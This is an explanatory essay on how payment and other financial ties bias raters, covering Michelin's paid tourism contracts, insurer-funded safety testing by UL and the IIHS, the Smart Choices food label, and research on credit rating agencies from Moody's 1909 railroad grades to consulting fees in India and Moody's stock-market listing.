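A contract with Michelin makes an area's restaurants eligible for stars. When Florida's first guide appeared, restaurants in Tampa could win a star, but those across the bay in St. Petersburg could not. They became eligible after the local tourism agency signed a two-year contract, according to Axios' *St. Petersburg to join Michelin Guide in latest Florida expansion* (2025). Tourism agencies that pay Michelin also get publicity through its marketing.

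Some of the money pays for what Michelin calls a "culinary audit", in which inspectors visit a place and judge whether its restaurants are ready for a guide. If they aren't, Michelin may advise the tourism board on how to improve. Twiggs said that Michelin turns down some places that are willing to pay and that some contracts never lead to a guide. Dubai's guide took about seven years.

Michelin has repeatedly said that the money does not buy stars, and a few results support this claim. Tampa's tourism agency paid, but the city's restaurants won no stars in the first Florida guide in 2022. Three restaurants there later won the area's first stars, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. Saudi Arabia's 2026 selection includes 51 restaurants, none with a star.

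These examples show that payment doesn't guarantee stars, but it could still earn a place a few more than it deserves. No published study appears to compare awards in paying and non-paying areas while allowing for differences between their restaurants. In Texas, Colorado and the American South, which all paid, 51 of the 478 restaurants in the most recent selections (11%) hold a star, and none holds three. In the edition for the Northeast, where Michelin had long covered New York, Chicago and Washington at its own expense, 121 of 664 (18%) hold a star. The lower share in the paying areas doesn't rule out favouritism. Michelin presumably went to New York and Chicago first because they had so many outstanding restaurants, so the Northeast would be likely to have a higher share even if payment did bring other areas the occasional star.

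A better comparison would follow the same place before and after it began to pay. In the early 2020s Michelin told Hungary, Slovenia and the Czech Republic, which it had covered free, that they would have to pay for continued coverage, and all three agreed. If their restaurants then gained stars faster than similar restaurants in countries whose funding did not change, that would be evidence of bias. This kind of stake test is one of the few available for restaurants, because star ratings can't be checked against a later event in the way bond ratings can be checked against defaults.

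### Renewals, restaurant lists and sponsors

Tourism boards care about the results, whatever their contracts with Michelin say. In emails obtained by Axios, Liz Bittner, who runs the regional marketing agency Travel South USA, wrote that a few states feared getting no recognition and were "reluctant to commit". Axios' *With Michelin's Southern expansion, tourism boards made restaurant recommendations* (2025) is the most detailed account of how one of these deals came about. The contracts also expire, and a board that has paid for three years without its restaurants winning recognition will find it hard to justify paying for another three. The Texas agreement had run out by October 2026 and talks were continuing, according to WBAP's *Michelin Guide’s $2.7M Texas Deal Ends, Dallas Coverage Now Uncertain* (2026).

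Michelin has a reason to want some restaurant in Texas to get a star, but still no obvious reason to care which restaurant in Dallas gets one. The tourism money is therefore more likely to bias comparisons between regions than comparisons within a region. Gwendal Poullennec, the guide's international director, told reporters in Philadelphia that one star should have the same value there as in New York, Paris or Tokyo, and the new funding threatens that promise most.

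Michelin has some safeguards. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The city is excited about the Michelin Guide coming* (2025) reports that inspectors come from 30 countries and decide as a group, and an inspector who spoke by telephone at the Paris event said her teams work separately from the business side. Michelin also screens the places that pay it. Its chief inspector for North America said the company won't open talks with a place whose food scene lacks sufficient "maturity", according to Axios' *Michelin may have dinged Virginia's food scene, docs suggest* (2025). If Michelin takes money only from places where it already expects to find good restaurants, stars will follow payment even without favouritism. The screening also makes favouritism harder to detect, because paid coverage will rarely end with no stars, whether or not Michelin favours the places that pay.

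The Southern deal also gave tourism agencies a small part in the selection. Bittner asked them for lists of restaurants to consider, due about six weeks before the public announcement, and suggested including chefs who had won awards or were becoming better known locally. She later said that the agencies have no control over the selection and learn the results at the same time as the press. Still, inspectors have limited time, and a restaurant on a list has a better chance of a visit than one nobody has mentioned.

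The clearest distortion is in which restaurants get rated. According to Axios' *It would've cost Virginia $360k to be in Michelin's South guide* (2025), Virginia refused to pay $360,000 over three years and is missing from the Southern guide. One Virginia restaurant, the Inn at Little Washington, has held three stars since 2019 because Michelin counts it as part of the Washington region, but an equally talented cook in Richmond cannot get a star. A restaurant's absence from the guide traditionally meant that Michelin did not recommend it. Few diners can tell that in much of the United States it now means that nobody signed a contract.

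Much of this is confidential, so readers can't easily allow for it. Florida's local agencies signed non-disclosure agreements, and a Miami official said releasing the details could jeopardise the project. In its slides for the Southern states, Michelin told them not to reveal specific budgets. Michelin also doesn't publish the guide's revenue, so outsiders can't tell whether any one tourism board supplies 10% of it, which is the SEC's limit for a single client of a credit rating agency.

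Other income gives Michelin a stake in particular winners, because a sponsor that owns restaurants, unlike a tourism board, wants its own to win. Resorts World Sentosa, a casino resort, was a title sponsor of the first Singapore guide in 2016, and four of its restaurants won seven stars between them. Two of the four belonged to Joël Robuchon, the most decorated chef in Michelin's history, so the stars may well have been deserved.

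Michelin bought a hotel booking site in 2018 and earns a commission of about 15% on each booking. Its inspectors also award hotels "keys", the equivalent of its restaurant stars. Michelin therefore has a financial reason to favour hotels it can book, which it did not have as a tyre maker. The company says a hotel need not be bookable on its site to earn a key.

### Insurers who pay for fires and crashes

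Insurers are the best-known raters whose own losses depend on the accuracy of their ratings. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of a bureau that fire insurers set up in 1894. Its founder, William Henry Merrill, was an electrical engineer who had come to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair. Manufacturers paid for tests, much as bond issuers pay for ratings. But insurers backed the laboratory, and UL shows that a fee from the rated party matters less when the people in charge bear the cost of a wrong grade.

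That protection weakened as fees from manufacturers replaced the insurers' support and the insurers eventually gave up control. UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company in 2012. That company, now called UL Solutions, sold shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024, though a nonprofit affiliate kept control. As with other paid certifiers, the protection now comes from the company's reputation, recognition by regulators and the threat of lawsuits.

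A manufacturer could deceive the laboratory even before then. Reliance Electric bought the circuit-breaker maker Federal Pacific Electric in 1979 and disclosed the next year that the firm had obtained UL listings by improper means, which UL itself had not exposed. There seems to be no study linking UL's marks to fires the way researchers have linked crash ratings to deaths, so the case for UL's early accuracy rests mostly on its incentives and survival.

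The evidence on cars is much better. US car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and still fund it. Since 1995 it has rated cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor based on a frontal crash test. In the test, 40% of the car's width strikes a barrier that crumples, at 40 miles per hour. The IIHS added a side-impact test in 2003.

Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, compared the ratings with driver deaths in actual collisions, controlling for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. When another vehicle struck the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 64% for cars rated acceptable and 49% for cars rated marginal, so the risk of death fell with each better rating. For the original frontal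 test, the institute reports that drivers of cars rated good are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

Teoh and Lund worked for the institute, which has an interest in showing that its tests matter, so the rater was checking its own ratings. But the data on deaths come from a public federal record of fatal crashes, so anyone can repeat the analysis. Another problem is that careful drivers may choose safer cars. The study reduces this problem by comparing only people in side crashes, but can't eliminate it because some crashes are more violent than others.

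Carmakers can design for a test even when its ratings predict deaths. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added a frontal test in which only the outer quarter of the car, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one would have earned a good rating for the passenger's. A rater with a stake in high grades would have had little reason to run that experiment, but the institute published the results and began rating the passenger side the following year.

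An insurer's interest still differs from a driver's. Insurers can raise premiums to cover losses they expect, so a steady number of deaths and injuries costs them less than an unexpected rise. They also pay for repairs, so they could prefer a car that is cheap to fix over one that is slightly safer. The crash ratings are credible because they match the record of deaths, and the insurers' stake helps explain that match.

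### The Smart Choices food label

In the summer of 2009, several of the largest US food companies, including Kellogg's, Kraft and General Mills, began printing a green tick and the words "Smart Choices" on the front of packages. Food companies and nutrition experts had drawn up the criteria together. Companies that joined paid up to $100,000 a year, depending on their sales.

That September, The New York Times reported that the tick appeared on Froot Loops, a children's cereal that was 41% sugar by weight. The programme allowed cereals 12 grams of sugar a serving, and Froot Loops contained 12 grams. The companies' interest had shaped the standard, not the test results, so a laboratory that repeated the measurements would have confirmed every grade. *Choosing Front-of-Package Food Labelling Nutritional Criteria* (Roberto and colleagues, 2012) applied a different standard, the scoring system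 that British regulators use to restrict food advertising to children. Of 100 products with the tick, 64 failed it.

The label lasted only months. The Food and Drug Administration warned that it would act against misleading labels, Connecticut's attorney general opened an investigation, and the programme suspended itself in October 2009. The label was unusually easy to expose because US law already required the sugar content to appear on the side of the same box, and few rated parties have to print the evidence against a rating next to it. In the earlier inequality, the chance of exposure was close to one and the delay close to zero.

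Smart Choices left far less of a history than Michelin did, a common problem with cases like these. Suppose a hundred firms had started guides in 1900, all with anonymous inspectors who paid their own bills, and 99 had failed. A historian of the survivor would probably credit the inspectors for its success. Michelin also had a rich parent company, an early start and few serious rivals, and there is no otherwise identical guide that lacked just one of these advantages. Isolating the effect of who pays requires many similar things graded by several raters under different payment arrangements, and an outcome to check the grades against. Corporate bonds come closest to meeting these requirements.

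## Credit ratings when the payer or the competition changed

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and how much lenders would recover if it didn't. Moody's, S&P and Fitch do at least 95% of the corporate bond rating business, according to Penn State. Corporate bonds allow both the stake test and the outcome test because several agencies grade the same bond, two of them changed who pays them on known dates, and the borrower eventually either repays or doesn't.

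S&P and Fitch grades run from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D. Moody's writes some of them differently (Aaa, Aa, Baa). Pluses and minuses divide most of the letters, and one step on the divided scale, such as from A to A−, is a *notch*. Grades of BBB− and above are investment grade. S&P gives a borrower a D, for *default*, when the borrower files for bankruptcy or misses a payment that S&P doesn't expect it to make within a grace period. Default is rare. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, report that about 1% of the US firms in their 1995–2006 data defaulted within three years.

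### Ratings that investors paid for

In April 1909 John Moody published a book of letter grades for most of the railroad bonds listed in New York, the first ratings of company securities. Investors bought the book, the railroads paid nothing, and no regulation referred to the grades. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, used this episode to test whether investors learn anything from ratings. This is hard to test today because a downgrade can force institutions to sell a bond even if they learn nothing from it.

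A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so it goes up when the price goes down. Some of Moody's grades were worse than the bonds' yields had implied. After Moody's published the grades, the yields of these bonds rose by 14 to 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to bonds that received the same grade without a bad surprise. This was 2.9% to 5.3% of the average yield. Within a few months, the financial press was printing tables of bonds with the same grade and recommending trades based on the differences in their yields.

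Moody's grades also narrowed the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell, which tends to be wide when some traders know more than others. Moody concentrated on safer bonds, so simply comparing rated and unrated bonds would be misleading. But he graded every bond of any railroad that had some high-quality bonds, so a few poor bonds got a grade only because of the railroad that issued them. Bernstein and colleagues used these bonds to separate the effect of the grade from the quality of the bond, and still found a substantial narrowing.

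Anyone willing to work through the railroads' accounts could have produced most of these grades, and Moody and his competitors had been publishing those accounts for years. A simple letter grade still seems to have helped investors who found the figures hard to interpret. This does not prove that the grades were accurate, since prices would also have moved if investors had trusted a rater who was wrong.

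Competitors followed, with Poor's publishing its first bond ratings in 1922, Standard Statistics in 1923 and Fitch in 1924 (Financial History, 2015). Poor's and Standard Statistics merged in 1941 to form Standard & Poor's. By then regulators had begun to rely on ratings. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) reports that in 1931 regulators made banks value lower-rated bonds at market prices, and in 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in the rating manuals.

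### Why the agencies began to charge issuers

Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. The usual explanation is that the agencies made money by selling manuals, and cheap photocopying made it easy for customers to share them instead of buying their own. Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017) add in their research review, *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, that companies became more anxious to show lenders a grade after the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970, so the agencies could charge for it.

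S&P disclosed its prices in 2008. Companies paid up to 4.25 basis points of the amount they borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could earn S&P $212,500. Large and frequent borrowers could negotiate their fees. The agencies also collect a smaller annual fee for as long as they rate a bond, which gives them a reason to keep a client happy after the initial rating.

### S&P's switch in 1974

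For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both graded the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this overlap to measure what happened when S&P changed sides. They took corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, and their comparison amounts to

D = (S₁ − M₁) − (S₀ − M₀)

where S and M are the average grades from S&P and Moody's, 0 marks bonds issued before S&P's switch and 1 marks those issued after it. A recession, or a run of weaker borrowers, should lower both agencies' grades and so drop out of D.

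Before the switch, S&P rated the same bond lower than Moody's did. The difference disappeared after S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. If a category here means a whole letter, as it did on Moody's scale until 1982, the rise was about 0.6 of a modern notch. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise reduced issuers' borrowing costs by roughly 10 basis points, or $51,000 a year in 1974, which implies a typical bond of about $51 million.

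S&P gave higher grades only to bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees and to bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had relaxed its standards in 1974 for an unrelated reason, the grades of small, safe bonds should have risen too. This pattern is the strongest part of the case against issuer-pays because it links the size of the change to the size of the stake. An average across all bonds can also understate the effect on the affected ones. For example, if half the bonds had been in the affected group, their grades would have risen by 40% of a category.

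### Whether the higher grades were wrong

If the agency with lower ratings raises them to match the other's, it may have become too generous or stopped being too harsh. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues for the second explanation. Bonsall studied both agencies' switches to charging issuers and found that an agency predicted defaults more accurately and earlier after switching, relative to one that still charged investors. When the issuer-paid agency was the more optimistic of the two, the rated company later earned higher profits.

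Better information could explain this. Becker and Milbourn note that an agency considers a company's unpublished figures only if the company pays for the rating, so a paying company can show its agency information that an investor-paid agency never sees.

Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose 100 companies look like BBB risks from their published accounts, but half of them deserve an A. An agency that sees only those accounts grades them all BBB and is right about 50. Once the companies start to pay, they show the agency their internal records, and it correctly moves the 50 better ones up to A. To please some important clients, it also moves up ten that deserve a BBB. It is now right about 90 companies. The average grade has risen by 0.6 of a category, 0.5 from better information and 0.1 from rating inflation. Researchers who measured only the average grade would find the full rise,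 while those who measured accuracy would find that the ratings had improved.

The pattern across bonds makes information alone a less plausible explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Weak borrowers have the most reason to press for a better grade, but they may also have the most information to reveal. The most useful evidence would be default rates at each grade before and after the switch, measured separately for bonds with high and low fees.

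Behr and colleagues made part of that comparison for a different event. On 26 June 1975 the SEC tied the capital that securities brokers must hold to the ratings of their bonds, and counted only ratings from recognised agencies, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Companies then needed a rating from one of the three, regardless of how accurate that agency's ratings were. Behr and colleagues compared the Moody's ratings in force at the end of May 1975 with those it issued from July 1975 to December 1978, counting defaults until the end of 1987. Among bonds with the same grade, those rated after the rule were more likely to default, even though they had less time to do so.

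The earlier group contained many borrowers that had already survived for years, while the later one consisted of new ratings. This difference probably doesn't explain the break, because it would exist at any date, and Behr and colleagues found no similar break when they repeated the exercise with false dates for the rule. Moody's had been charging issuers since 1970, so its change of payer can't easily explain a change in 1975 either.

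The SEC's rule makes it harder to isolate the effect of S&P's switch. Jiang and colleagues could observe 54 months after the switch, but only the first 12 came before the rule. Comparing S&P with Moody's removes any effect that the rule had on both agencies, but not an extra effect on S&P. Behr and colleagues examined those 12 months and concluded that the rule mattered more than the change of payer. However, they used Moody's grades, which provide little evidence of how the switch affected S&P's.

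Before-and-after comparisons can show that grades moved when the payer changed, and comparison with a second agency can rule out causes that affected both equally. Neither method can separate the effects of two changes that came close together. A larger sample doesn't help much, because even ten thousand bonds reflect only one agency's decision to switch payers. S&P also chose when to switch, and may have changed its staff or methods at the same time.

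### Competition from Fitch and other agencies

Competition changed more gradually than the payer did, and at a different pace in each industry. Fitch was a small agency until new managers recapitalised it in 1989, and mergers in 1997 and 2000 made it a full competitor to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn tested whether the two older agencies' ratings changed most in the industries where Fitch grew most, as some of the reputation models predict.

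Becker and Milbourn found that a rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's market share was associated with S&P grades that were 0.19 notches higher, equivalent to one firm in five moving up a notch. The figure fell to one firm in nine when they followed the same firms over time and adjusted for changes in the firms' accounts. For individual bonds, it was one in 17. Based on the estimates for firms, Fitch's total growth in the median industry would have raised grades by 0.2 to 0.3 notches.

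The ratings also became less informative. They tracked bond yields less closely in industries where Fitch had a large market share. A speculative-grade firm was 7.7 times as likely as an investment-grade firm to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely where it was high. These figures come from one version of the analysis, and the data contain only about 190 defaults.

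Becker and Milbourn tried to rule out explanations other than competition. Fitch did not grow faster in industries that were borrowing more or earning more. Defaults were no harder to predict from company accounts where Fitch was strong, so Fitch had not simply expanded where firms were hard to assess. Issuers also could not easily shop for ratings by hiding a bad one, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold to the US public, whether or not the issuer pays. Unsolicited ratings can deter this even if they are rare, because an issuer that expects to be rated anyway gains little by refusing to pay.

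Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. Using the same measure of Fitch's market share, they found no relation between that share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. For example, if an industry became safer in ways that don't show up in company accounts while Fitch was winning business there, S&P would be right to give higher ratings, but Fitch would appear to be the cause.

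The claim that Fitch's growth inflated corporate ratings is therefore doubtful, and even the original estimates showed only a modest effect. Finding no effect on the level of ratings doesn't by itself explain why they predicted defaults less well.

Studies of other markets have not produced a general rule. HKUST (2023) summarises research on Japan, where the SEC's recognition of a local agency, JCR, weakened S&P's position. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Bae, Driss and Roberts describe studies of insurers and of Egan-Jones, a US agency that charged investors.

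| Agency that entered or grew | Rated parties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fitch | US companies | S&P and Moody's graded higher; disputed |
| Fitch | Governments | S&P and Moody's graded higher |
| DBRS, a Canadian agency | Governments | S&P and Moody's graded lower |
| JCR | Japanese companies | S&P graded higher |
| S&P, against A.M. Best | Insurers | S&P demanded more than A.M. Best for a similar grade |
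| Egan-Jones | US companies | S&P graded lower, and its grades tracked risk better |

The Egan-Jones result is the easiest to explain. Investors' subscriptions funded Egan-Jones, so issuers could not threaten to take their fees there, and S&P had no new rival for its clients. But investors could now see a second opinion on the same company, which made an inflated grade easier to spot. The contrast between Fitch and DBRS in the market for government ratings is harder to explain, especially because *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports evidence that DBRS was also fairly lenient.

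### Mortgage securities before 2008

The worst failures came in *structured products*, which are securities made from slices of loan pools. Losses hit the bottom slice, or tranche, first, so the top tranche can be much safer than the loans. A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) is one such security, and its pool often contained tranches of earlier mortgage securities.

Suppose a pool holds two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and its top tranche loses money only if both default. The chance of a loss is 1% if the loans default independently and 10% if they always default together. The tranche's rating therefore depends heavily on how closely the agency assumes the loans are linked, and years of rising house prices offered little evidence about that. An agency could choose a convenient assumption with little risk that a buyer would prove it wrong before the loans defaulted.

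In 2007, 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with 1% of corporate issues. By the end of June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90% of the 2005–2007 CDO tranches it originally rated AAA, and 80% had fallen below investment grade, according to figures in Bae, Driss and Roberts.

Mass downgrades show that the ratings were badly wrong, but not that fees were the reason. An honest agency that underestimated the chance of a national fall in house prices would have made many of the same mistakes. Comparing ratings with the agencies' own models gives better evidence of bias. In a study that Bae, Driss and Roberts review, Griffin and Tang compared the share of each CDO that a major agency rated AAA with the share that its model supported. The correlation was only 0.49, and upward adjustments were common. Rating more of a CDO AAA than the agency's own model supported is close to the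 definition of rating inflation, although analysts could have had sound reasons for some of the adjustments.

Thousands of companies issue bonds, but a few investment banks dominated structured products, and they worked closely with the rating agencies on the design. An agency that lost one of these banks as a client would also lose its future deals. Between 2000 and 2006, large issuers of mortgage securities got AAA ratings for a bigger share of each deal than small issuers did, and the large issuers' securities later lost more value. Excessive optimism about housing alone would not obviously explain why the biggest clients got the most generous ratings.

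Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn say the growth in the industry's profits was concentrated in structured products. These products also lacked the usual check from unsolicited ratings. Anyone can rate a public company from its accounts, but the bank that builds a CDO can withhold the details from an agency it hasn't hired. Many buyers accepted the AAA rating without question, and for regulated buyers it was often all they needed.

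### Downgrades that cost the client money

After the crisis, the agencies argued that the trouble was confined to complex products. Some earlier evidence supported them. Covitz and Harrison studied about 2,000 rating changes by S&P and Moody's between 1997 and 2002, and looked for cases where bond prices had fallen well before a downgrade, a sign that the agency was late. This happened less often with large issuers, the opposite of what favouritism towards them would produce.

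Herpfer and Maturana (2025) measured the stake more directly in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* Some bank loans set the borrower's interest rate by its credit rating, according to a schedule in the contract. Walt Disney arranged such a loan in 2005, for up to $2.25 billion. A downgrade from A+ to A would have left its interest rate unchanged, but a further downgrade to A− would have added one basis point, or up to $225,000 a year. The typical downgrade in their data cost the borrower $520,000 a year. Because schedules have uneven steps like these, a downgrade can cost a company money at one time and nothing at another under the same contract.

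The agencies made the costly downgrades more slowly and less often. An increase of one standard deviation in the cost lowered the chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points a quarter, or 26%. Over a year, that would reduce a firm's chance of a downgrade from about 10% to about 7%. The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate, especially for clients likely to be more profitable.

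An agency might also have a respectable reason to hold back, since a downgrade that raises a struggling company's interest bill makes default more likely, but that doesn't explain why agencies would be more patient with profitable clients. Companies with more to lose might also be better at hiding bad news, so Herpfer and Maturana looked at a collapse in commodity prices, which any agency could see. They found the same reluctance to downgrade the affected firms. They also found that, among firms with the same grade, those for which a downgrade would cost more were closer to default on a standard measure of risk.

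The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged interest margins about 6% higher for each standard deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade. This makes sense, because the promise of a higher rate after a downgrade is worth less if the downgrade comes late. Banks were also more likely to sell such loans, and sold them sooner. Much of the extra yield had disappeared a year after the loan began, which suggests that the mutual funds and other investors who bought the loans were less aware of the risk and so bore most of the cost.

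S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over their ratings of mortgage securities and promised to keep business concerns out of their grades. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements changed this behaviour, which stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016. Their evidence covers the $900 billion market for loans whose interest depends on ratings. An agency has less reason to delay when a bond's interest does not depend on its rating.

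### When investors want a high grade

Charging investors removes the issuer's influence over the agency, but investors also have a stake in the ratings. US insurers, which own more than 30% of the country's investment-grade corporate bonds, must hold capital against them based on their ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) gives the capital charge per $100 of bonds as $0.40 for ratings of A− or better, $1.30 for the BBB grades and $4.60 for the BB grades. Insurers therefore benefit when a risky bond with a high yield gets a high rating, because they earn the yield while holding less capital.

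Under the rules, an extra rating can also change how much capital an insurer needs. If a bond has two ratings, the lower one counts, and if it has three or more, the second lowest counts. Suppose an insurer owns $10 million of a bond that Moody's grades just below investment grade and S&P just above it. The lower grade applies, and the insurer needs $460,000 of capital. If a third agency then grades the bond BBB, the second lowest rating is investment grade and the requirement falls to $130,000, even if nobody believes the new rating.

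Fazeli looked for this bias in Egan-Jones's ratings between 2013 and 2015. A recently issued bond with a yield in the top quarter for its grade had about 2.8 times the odds of a better Egan-Jones rating as one in the bottom quarter, after controlling for the bond's features and the company's finances. A higher yield normally signals higher risk, so an agency concerned only with risk should lean the other way. Moody's ratings did not show the pattern. The result fits the insurers' interests, but it rests on 768 ratings of bonds from only 89 companies, and the effect did not rise steadily with yield. The estimate for bonds in the third quarter by yield was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

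Direct comparisons don't clearly favor either payment model. Bae, Driss and Roberts describe a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared S&P with Egan-Jones between 1999 and 2009. S&P's ratings were about a fifth of a notch more generous than Egan-Jones's where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, for instance where the company was likely to borrow again soon. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. S&P and Fitch have the same payment model, so the difference must come from something else, such as their methods, their staff or how much their reputations are worth.

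Egan-Jones's ratings had no official standing until the SEC recognised the agency in December 2007. Before then, its subscribers had little use for the ratings except as information, much like the buyers of Moody's book in 1909. Strobl and Xia's data come mostly from before recognition and Fazeli's entirely from after it, which may be why Egan-Jones looks like the stricter agency in one study and the more lenient one in the other. But an earlier study by Bruno and colleagues, which Fazeli cites, examined the effect of recognition and found no material change in the quality of the agency's ratings.

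## Ownership, consulting and advertising as sources of bias

A rater can change who pays for its ratings and still have other reasons to please the companies it rates. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) reports that Moody's earned $2.4 billion from ratings in 2014 and another $1.1 billion from selling services for measuring and managing risk. Moody's largest shareholders have also owned shares in companies it rates. Magazines that review wines or investment funds sell advertising to wineries and fund companies. Among AI raters, Arena sells evaluation services to developers, and Meta owns part of Scale AI.

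Researchers usually look for this kind of bias by comparing two raters that grade the same things, where only one rater has a tie to them. The calculation is the same as for S&P's 1974 switch, but it compares companies with and without the tie instead of bonds issued before and after the switch. If, for example, Moody's rates companies that share an owner with it 0.6 notches higher than S&P does, and other companies 0.2 notches higher, the estimated bias is 0.4 notches. The method can't detect a bias that both raters share, so a low estimate doesn't prove that either is accurate.

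### Consulting fees in India

India's securities regulator has required rating agencies since May 2010 to disclose how much of each issuer's payments were for services other than ratings. Three agencies, CRISIL, ICRA and CARE, sold such services to the companies they rated. S&P's parent company owned 67% of CRISIL, and Moody's owned half of ICRA. Baghai and Becker matched the disclosures to ratings of 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, of which 473 bought non-rating services at some point.

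Companies that paid for these services had ratings about three notches higher than those of other companies, after adjusting for industry. Most of that gap arose because companies that buy advice differ from those that don't. About 31% of the AAA ratings came from an agency that also sold the company other services, compared with less than 1% of the speculative-grade ratings. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year, when it had bought services from some of them but not others. A strong balance sheet or a good manager should affect all of those ratings, so neither can explain a gap between them.

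| Comparison | Extra notches from the agency that sold other services |
|---|---|
| Paying and non-paying companies, adjusted for industry | About 3 |
| Same company and year, different agencies | 0.33 |
| Same company and year, adjusted for each agency's strictness that year | 0.30 |
| The adjusted comparison, without financial companies | 0.25 |
| The adjusted comparison, financial companies only | 0.08 (not distinguishable from zero) |
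| The adjusted comparison, companies with differing ratings near a key threshold | 1.02 |

The thresholds in the last row, AA− and BBB−, determine whether certain Indian insurers and mutual funds may buy a bond, so a company just below one of them gains most from a more generous rating. But Baghai and Becker identified these companies by the same ratings they were studying, which can distort the estimate, and they advise treating it with caution.

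Companies that paid more also got higher ratings. Baghai and Becker's formula adds one million rupees to every payment before taking the logarithm, so doubling the median payment of 0.52 million rupees (about $7,600) corresponds to about 0.1 notches. The largest payment, about 43 million rupees, corresponds to about 1.4 notches compared with paying nothing. Baghai and Becker overstate their result when they say that doubling the payment corresponds to about 0.4 notches.

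Consulting clients defaulted more often than other companies with the same grade. They should have defaulted no more often if their higher grades were justified because consulting work had shown the agency that they were safer than they looked. Among companies given the same grade by the same agency in the same year, clients' default rate over the next year was 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average rate of 3.8% for all companies. The gap was about 12 points for speculative-grade companies, though fewer than 50 of nearly 6,600 observations in that group involved a client. Default rates also rose with the amount paid in most of the tests, but this link could not be distinguished from chance in the strictest test or in any test on speculative-grade companies.

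Selection could still explain part of the result. A company either defaults or doesn't, whichever agency rated it, so the default test has to compare different companies. Companies may also give their consulting work to the agency that already rates them most generously. Suppose two honest agencies make independent errors, and each company hires the one that gave it the higher grade. The hired agency's grades for its clients would be too high on average, for the same reason that the best of several ratings is too high when issuers shop for ratings. Its clients would then default more often than other companies with the same grade, even though neither agency had favoured its clients.

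The timing of the payments doesn't show whether they influenced the ratings. The previous year's payments predict a company's rating at least as well as the current year's, as one would expect if the money influenced the rating. But ratings change slowly, so last year's payment may have followed a high rating. Baghai and Becker also raise the possibility that companies use the consulting work to learn how to get a better rating from the agency's models. Investors get a less reliable rating in all of these cases, but only favouritism would be deliberate on the agency's part.

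Baghai and Becker describe a 2012 American study in which Butler and Cornaggia found no such pattern for ordinary rating fees. The study used bond prospectuses that reported what the issuer had paid the agencies, and found no statistically significant relation between the fee and the rating. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The kind of payment may also explain the difference, because rating fees tend to follow a fixed schedule, whereas a company and an agency can agree on almost any amount of consulting work.

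### Moody's after its stock-market listing

Moody's belonged to Dun & Bradstreet, a business-information company, until October 2000, when it became a separate company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Issuers had been paying Moody's since 1970 and continued to do so, but its managers now had to consider the company's own share price. For 2001 and 2002, Moody's judged its executives against growth targets of 15% for earnings per share and 12.5% each for revenue and operating income.

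In *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou compared Moody's and S&P's initial ratings of 8,505 new corporate bonds. Moody's was on average 0.30 notches stricter than S&P in the five years before it went public, and 0.29 notches more generous in the five years after. S&P's ratings did not change significantly after controlling for bond and issuer characteristics, so the shift of 0.59 notches seems to have come from Moody's. Most of the shift appeared quickly, since comparing only 1999 with 2001 gives a shift of 0.48 notches.

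Moody's ratings rose most for large bond issuers, financial companies and the biggest sellers of structured products, which could bring it the most business. Kedia and colleagues also looked at CDOs. Before the listing, the share of a CDO that Moody's rated AAA was 2.3 percentage points smaller than the share S&P rated AAA, and afterwards it was 2.6 points larger. Only 39 of the 308 CDOs dated from before the listing, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from bonds.

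Moody's also became more generous in the industries where Fitch, which was expanding in the same years, gained least. The amount lenders recovered after a default barely changed, from 47.7% of face value to 49.0%. A larger rise could have justified higher grades, because Moody's takes more account of recoveries than S&P does.

The evidence on accuracy is less clear. In a draft, Kedia and colleagues concluded that Moody's ratings had become less accurate relative to S&P's. In the version published in 2014, they say only that there is little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative. They also acknowledge that they studied a single event. Anything else that affected Moody's but not S&P around 2000 would look like an effect of the listing.

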